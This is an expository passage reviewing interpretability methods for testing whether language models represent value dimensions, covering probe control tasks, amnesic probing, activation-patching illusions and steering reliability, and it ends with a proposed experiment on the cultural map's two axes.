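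Ablating the probe's direction can misleadingly suggest that the model uses all of it, because the ablation changes text B's activation to (−1, 1) and reverses the model's choice. Correlations with the model's choices can also mislead, because the Nordic number correlates with the logit gap at 0.6 but doesn't influence it.

A researcher has to change one number at a time to tell the two apart. Setting the Nordic number to its average in every text changes no choices, while doing the same to the secular number removes every logit gap. In a real model, nobody knows in advance how to split a direction into such parts, so researchers combine several imperfect tests.

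### Controls for probes

A successful probe may have learned the labels itself without relying on anything the model represents about them. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) proposed a way to measure this. Hewitt and Liang trained probes to recognise parts of speech, such as nouns and verbs, from the activations of an early language model called ELMo. They then assigned each word in the vocabulary a random part of speech, kept it the same wherever the word appeared, and trained the same kind of probe on these labels. Grammar could not help with this control task because the labels were random, so the probes could learn it only by memorising each word's label.

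A linear probe got 97.2 percent of the real labels right and 71.2 percent of the random ones. A more flexible probe, a small neural network, got 97.3 and 92.8 percent. Hewitt and Liang call the difference between the two accuracies selectivity. It was 26.0 points for the linear probe and 4.5 for the flexible one, which could memorise almost any set of labels.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the control task doesn't resemble language, because it requires a word like "love" to be always a noun or always a verb. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that selectivity would rank its own probe last among those it compared, while its other tests suggested the opposite. Selectivity may therefore be a poor way to compare different kinds of probe.

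It remains a standard baseline. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, treats high selectivity as a sign that the activations encode the property. But a selective probe may still detect only something correlated with the property. For example, a probe for country scores might detect only each country's region.

*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) controls for the region problem. The study copied activations from a model's written reasoning into other runs and trained probes to predict which copies would succeed. Copies from early in the reasoning succeeded more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting position. To rule this out, the study compared the real labels with labels shuffled only among activations from the same position. All 50 of its main probes did better on the real labels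 than on the shuffled ones, by an average of 0.284 in AUC for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.263 for Qwen-2.5-7B.

For the cultural map, a researcher could shuffle country scores within each cultural zone, so that Sweden might get Denmark's score but never Jordan's. A probe that distinguished only the zones would predict the shuffled scores about as well as the real ones.

### Removing information

If a model uses some information, removing it should change what the model does. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) tested this on BERT, an early model that fills in missing words. They trained a linear probe for a grammatical property, removed the directions the probe used, trained another probe on what remained, and repeated this until probes did barely better than always guessing the most common label. They then measured how well BERT could still predict words. As a control, they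 removed the same number of random directions.

| Property | Probe accuracy (%) | Directions removed | Word accuracy after removal (%) | After removing random directions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech (12 types) | 92.3 | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Names of people, places and so on | 93.5 | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| End of a phrase | 83.1 | 22 | 94.3 | 93.9 |
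| Grammatical relation | 76.0 | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 |

BERT predicted about 94 percent of words correctly before any removal. It evidently relies on parts of speech, since removing them lowered accuracy by 32 points, while removing random directions lowered it by 4. Phrase boundaries were easy to read, but removing them did not lower accuracy. The result for grammatical relations is hard to interpret, because BERT's activations have only 768 dimensions, and removing 738 random ones lowered accuracy almost as much. Across the six properties tested, probe accuracy had almost no relation to how much removing the property lowered BERT's accuracy.

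These figures are for words that BERT could see. When Elazar and colleagues hid the word, as in BERT's training, removing the directions for the starts and ends of phrases lowered accuracy by 0.8 and 1.5 points respectively, compared with 0.3 and 0.4 for random directions. A model can therefore use information slightly in one task and not at all in another. A direction for secular values might likewise affect advice about religious holidays but not answers to a questionnaire.

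Removing a direction can also take out more information than the researcher intended. Elazar and colleagues checked for this by giving the correct labels back to the model and retraining its last step. Accuracy recovered fully for parts of speech but only to 73.8 percent for grammatical relations. A researcher who removed a secular direction would need a similar check, such as testing whether the model can still answer factual questions about religion. If it can't, a change in its advice might come from lost knowledge.

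If researchers disable a direction and the model's behavior doesn't change, the model may still have been using that direction, because other parts of the model sometimes take over.

### Swapping values between texts

Activation patching is less likely than steering to push activations outside their normal range. It takes a text's position along a direction and inserts it into the model's run on another text. If $\mathbf{u}$ is a direction of length one, and $\mathbf{h}_A$ and $\mathbf{h}_B$ are the activations for texts A and B, the patched activation for B is

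$$\mathbf{h}'_B = \mathbf{h}_B + (\mathbf{u}\cdot\mathbf{h}_A - \mathbf{u}\cdot\mathbf{h}_B)\,\mathbf{u}$$

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) showed in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that even if the model now treats B as it would treat A, the direction may not carry the difference between them.

Their example is a tiny network that outputs whatever number $x$ it receives. Its activation has an idle number, a dormant number and a working number:

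$$\mathbf{h} = (x,\ 0,\ x), \qquad \text{output} = 0\times h_1 + 2\times h_2 + 1\times h_3$$

The idle number $h_1$ varies with the input but doesn't affect the output. The dormant number $h_2$ could affect the output but is always 0. Only the working number $h_3$ carries the input to the output. If we patch along a direction that mixes the idle and dormant numbers equally, from a run with $x=5$ into a run with $x=1$, the activation changes from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1). The output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, the same as in the run with $x=5$, even though this direction plays no part in the network's normal computation.

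The remedy is to drop the idle part and patch again. The dormant number is 0 in both runs, so this time nothing changes.

Makelov and colleagues found the same illusion in GPT-2 Small. They used sentences in which, for example, Mary and John go to a store and John gives something to someone, so the model should predict "Mary". They searched one layer's neurons for a direction that, when patched, would make the model favour "John". The best one reduced the model's preference for the right name by 46.7 percent on average, although patching all of the layer's neurons slightly increased that preference. When they removed the part of the direction that the rest of the model ignores, the reduction fell to 13.5 percent.

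A direction in the main activation, which each layer passes to the next, passed the same check. It reduced the preference by 140.7 percent, so the model favoured the wrong name on average. Without the ignored part, the direction reduced the preference by 127.5 percent.

Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that the distinction is artificial in their tiny network, because rotating its axes would turn the misleading direction into the working one. The argument is stronger in GPT-2, where earlier research had already identified which components perform the task.

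Most of the value vectors act on the main activation, where Makelov and colleagues think the illusion is less likely. But Abootorabi and colleagues tested optimised vectors, which researchers find by searching for an effect on the output, as Makelov and colleagues did. These vectors may steer through dormant parts of the model, which would help explain why they work without forming Schwartz's circle.

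### Ordinary differences between prompts

To show that a model uses a direction, a researcher has to explain choices that the model makes without interference. Suppose the holiday dilemma has two versions, one set in a hospital run by nuns and the other in a software firm. The model's logit gap differs by $\Delta z$ between them, and its position along the secular direction differs by $\Delta p$. If steering by one unit changes the logit gap by $\beta$, the share of the difference that the direction explains is roughly

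$$\frac{\beta\,\Delta p}{\Delta z}$$

With $\Delta z = 2$, $\Delta p = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.4$, the share is 0.2 / 2, or 10 percent. The model would respond to steering, but the other 90 percent of the difference between its two answers would come from something else. If this estimate is right, patching the software firm's position into the hospital version should move the logit gap by about 0.2.

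In the two-number example, texts A and B have the same position along the probe's direction, but their logit gaps differ by 2. The direction explains none of that difference, even though steering along it changes the model's output on both texts. No study of value directions appears to have reported what share of the differences in logit gaps its direction explains.

### How reliably steering works

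Steering results are usually averages, which can hide failures. In the thesis *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2025) built steering vectors for 36 behaviours and personality traits in Llama-2-7B-Chat, using 250 contrastive pairs for each, and tested each vector on 500 other questions. Steering worked on average, but it moved about a third of the answers in the wrong direction. For individual behaviours, this share ranged from 3 to 50 percent. If two thirds of answers move by 1 and a third move by −1, the average is 0.33, the same as if every answer had moved slightly in the right direction.

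Braun also built vectors for each behaviour from seven kinds of prompt, for instance with or without instructions and worked examples. Vectors for the same behaviour had cosines between 0.07 and 0.86, so some were nearly at right angles. The seven kinds of prompt still worked about equally well on average, and the same behaviours tended to be hard to steer whichever prompt Braun used. This suggests that better prompts won't make those behaviours easy to steer.

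Braun found that steering was more reliable when the individual pairs differed in similar ways and when the two groups of activations were well separated. In September 2026, Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, extended this to six models and 38 datasets. Their best predictor was a signal-to-noise ratio, the squared length of the steering vector divided by the total variance within the two groups:

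$$\text{SNR} = \frac{\lVert\mathbf{v}\rVert^2}{V_{+} + V_{-}}$$

This ratio had a correlation of 0.76 with how strongly answers responded to steering, so it accounted for about 58 percent of the variation. In artificial data where the true direction was known, the ratio had a rank correlation of 0.91 with how closely the steering vector matched that direction.

The ratio takes very little compute, and researchers could treat a low value as a sign that a value vector is probably unreliable. But a high value can't show that the model uses the vector, and Bhattarai and Alhanai describe their results as correlational. In the two-number example, the ratio is 32 / (2 + 2) = 8. Without the Nordic number, it is 16 / (1 + 1), which is also 8, so researchers can't tell from the ratio that the model doesn't use half of the vector.

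Sparse autoencoder features have a related problem, because researchers usually name them after the texts that activate them most. In May 2026, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, showed that such a name may not describe what the feature does when steered. One feature in Qwen3-1.7B was most active when the model said that it was an AI without feelings. If the feature controlled these disclaimers, boosting it should have produced more of them and suppressing it fewer. Instead, they became rarer in both directions:

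| Steering strength | −1000 | −500 | 0 | +500 | +1000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers with a disclaimer (%) | 3.1 | 72.9 | 87.5 | 34.4 | 0 |

At +500, the model wrote about being deep in contemplation, but only 12 of 96 answers were free of heavy repetition, so this wasn't a clean switch. A feature in Gemma-2-2B gave a clearer result. At a strength of −200, the share of answers with disclaimers fell from 97.2 to 61.1 percent, and the share written as "we" rose from 5.6 to 100 percent. The text was about as varied as before. A search through 50 features in Qwen found no other coherent switch, so they may be rare. Still, a researcher who tested a "tradition" feature at only one strength could miss such a switch.

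Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen also show why researchers who compare steering with random directions should look at the kind of change as well as its size. Suppressing three related features at once made Qwen fill recipes with meaningless codes in place of ingredients in 7 of 72 answers. Random directions that distorted the activations by about the same amount did this in 6 of 2,400 answers, but they also did damage of their own, making the text about a third less varied.

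### The cases against the four claims

This table shows how well each main experiment supports each of the four possible meanings of "the model has this dimension." "Partly" means the evidence is positive but weak or incomplete.

| Case | Readable | Arranged as in people | Steering changes answers | Used in the model's own choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distances between countries (Arif and colleagues) | Left out for map scores | Partly | Left out | Left out |
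| Cultural-map axes (Dang and colleagues) | Left out | Unclear, no firm human benchmark | Passed, without random directions | Left out |
| Schwartz's circle (Abootorabi and colleagues) | Probes only helped choose layers | Partly for averaged vectors, failed for optimised ones | Passed | Left out |
| Prompted and unprompted values (*Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression*) | Left out | Partly | Passed | Left out |
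| Links between 17 values (Kang and colleagues) | Left out | Failed, against a poor reference | Passed | Left out |
| Individualism features (Zhang, Wang and Su) | Partly | Left out | Passed on one question | Left out |
| American left and right (Kim and colleagues, Nourji, Tam) | Passed | Partly, mostly the party divide | Passed on some tasks | Unclear, one ablation study |

The last column has only one entry, Tam's ablation of the partisan direction, and that experiment did not include the model's ordinary answers for comparison.

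The evidence on arrangement is also weaker than some of the scores suggest. For example, *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression* rotated and scaled its value directions to fit Schwartz's circle. The fit for his four broad groups had an $R^2$ of 0.6 to 0.7, but four randomly placed points would average about 0.5 on such a test, by a calculation that isn't in the paper. The paper's comparison of all ten values with random baselines is better evidence, and the result was statistically significant.

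Correlated values make most of these results hard to interpret. A vector built from examples in which two values vary together will contain both, so researchers can't tell whether the model itself combines the values or the combination comes only from the examples.

The results also depend heavily on method and task. Averaged vectors roughly follow Schwartz's circle, but optimised ones don't. A political vector that made Llama-2's essays more conservative seemed to have the opposite effect when the model had to choose between two names. One test of one vector therefore can't establish how a model represents a value.

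Finally, almost all of this work used small open models, most with fewer than 10 billion parameters. Only the developers of the strongest closed models can record those models' activations. The patterns may not become clearer with size. The match to Schwartz's circle improved with size within two model families, but probe readings were also more prone to reverse during role-play in larger models. Current models also often reason in writing before they answer, whereas Dang and colleagues measured the choice before the model had written anything.

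### An experiment for the cultural map

One experiment could add the missing controls for both of the map's axes. It would start with dilemmas that have four endings, so that the axes vary independently. The holiday dilemma might have these:

| | Survival | Self-expression |
|---|---|---|
| Traditional | Keep the religious holidays, because a change might put jobs at risk | Keep them, because the staff signed a petition to keep them |
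| Secular | Replace them, because the new calendar would protect jobs | Replace them, because the staff signed a petition to choose their own days |

If $\mathbf{h}_{SE}$ is the activation for the secular and self-expressive ending, $\mathbf{h}_{TV}$ the one for the traditional and survival ending, and so on, the secular vector is the average over dilemmas of

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left[(\mathbf{h}_{SE}+\mathbf{h}_{SV})-(\mathbf{h}_{TE}+\mathbf{h}_{TV})\right]$$

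Petitions and job security each appear once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they should largely cancel. The self-expression vector uses the same four activations, with signs that compare the table's columns. The researchers would report the angle between the two vectors and compute the secular difference separately for the survival endings and the self-expression endings. If the two results pointed in different directions, the model would have no single secular direction for these dilemmas.

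Raters who don't know the purpose of the endings would score each one on both axes. People from several countries would then choose between the endings and answer the map's ten questions. People who are traditional and self-expressive, or secular and survival-oriented, would be especially useful, because their values don't follow the usual correlation between the axes. To find them, the researchers could follow *EVALUESTEER* (2025), which sorted World Values Survey respondents into four groups by whether they scored above or below zero on each axis. The researchers could use the scoring rule of Daryani and colleagues to put people and models on one scale.

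To test whether the directions can be read, the researchers would train probes on text about countries and test them on whole cultural zones left out of training. They would compare the results with those from scores shuffled within zones and from a text-embedding baseline. They would also check whether a probe trained on countries could tell the secular endings of the dilemmas from the traditional ones. If it couldn't, the model might represent differences between countries without representing the choice the dilemmas pose.

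The steering test would leave out one survey item at a time. A self-expression vector built without any examples about petitions should still make the model more likely to say it would sign one, and should affect its answers about national pride much less. A vector that captured only a topic would be unlikely to have both effects.

The researchers would repeat the steering with 199 vectors built from the same endings but with the value labels swapped at random, much as Yeste and Rosso shuffled the order of Schwartz's values. The probability that the real vector would do better than all 199 by chance is 1 in 200. They would also steer with random vectors of the same length to measure how much any push of that size changes the answers. They would steer in both directions at several strengths, and report how many individual answers moved the wrong way and whether the model's written explanations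 stayed coherent.

The last part would test whether the model uses the directions. The researchers would give the model many everyday versions of each dilemma, such as the hospital and the software firm, without assigning it a role or steering it. For each direction, they would calculate how much of the difference between the model's answers it explains. They would then set every version to the average position along that direction and see whether the answers became more alike. They would repeat this with random directions, and drop any part of the tested direction that doesn't affect later layers. They would also ask the model about general knowledge and religion to check whether they had damaged it.

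If the model used two separate directions, cancelling the secular one would make its choices between religious and secular options more alike across versions, but hardly affect its choices between security and participation. Cancelling the self-expression direction would mainly make the choices between security and participation more alike. If cancelling either direction affected both kinds of choice equally, the model would probably be using a shared contrast, such as permissive against restrictive. If both directions steered the model well but cancelling them changed nothing, its ordinary choices would probably depend on something else, or on a backup elsewhere in the model. The researchers could run these tests on base and instruction-tuned models of several sizes from one open family, to see which results hold as models grow.
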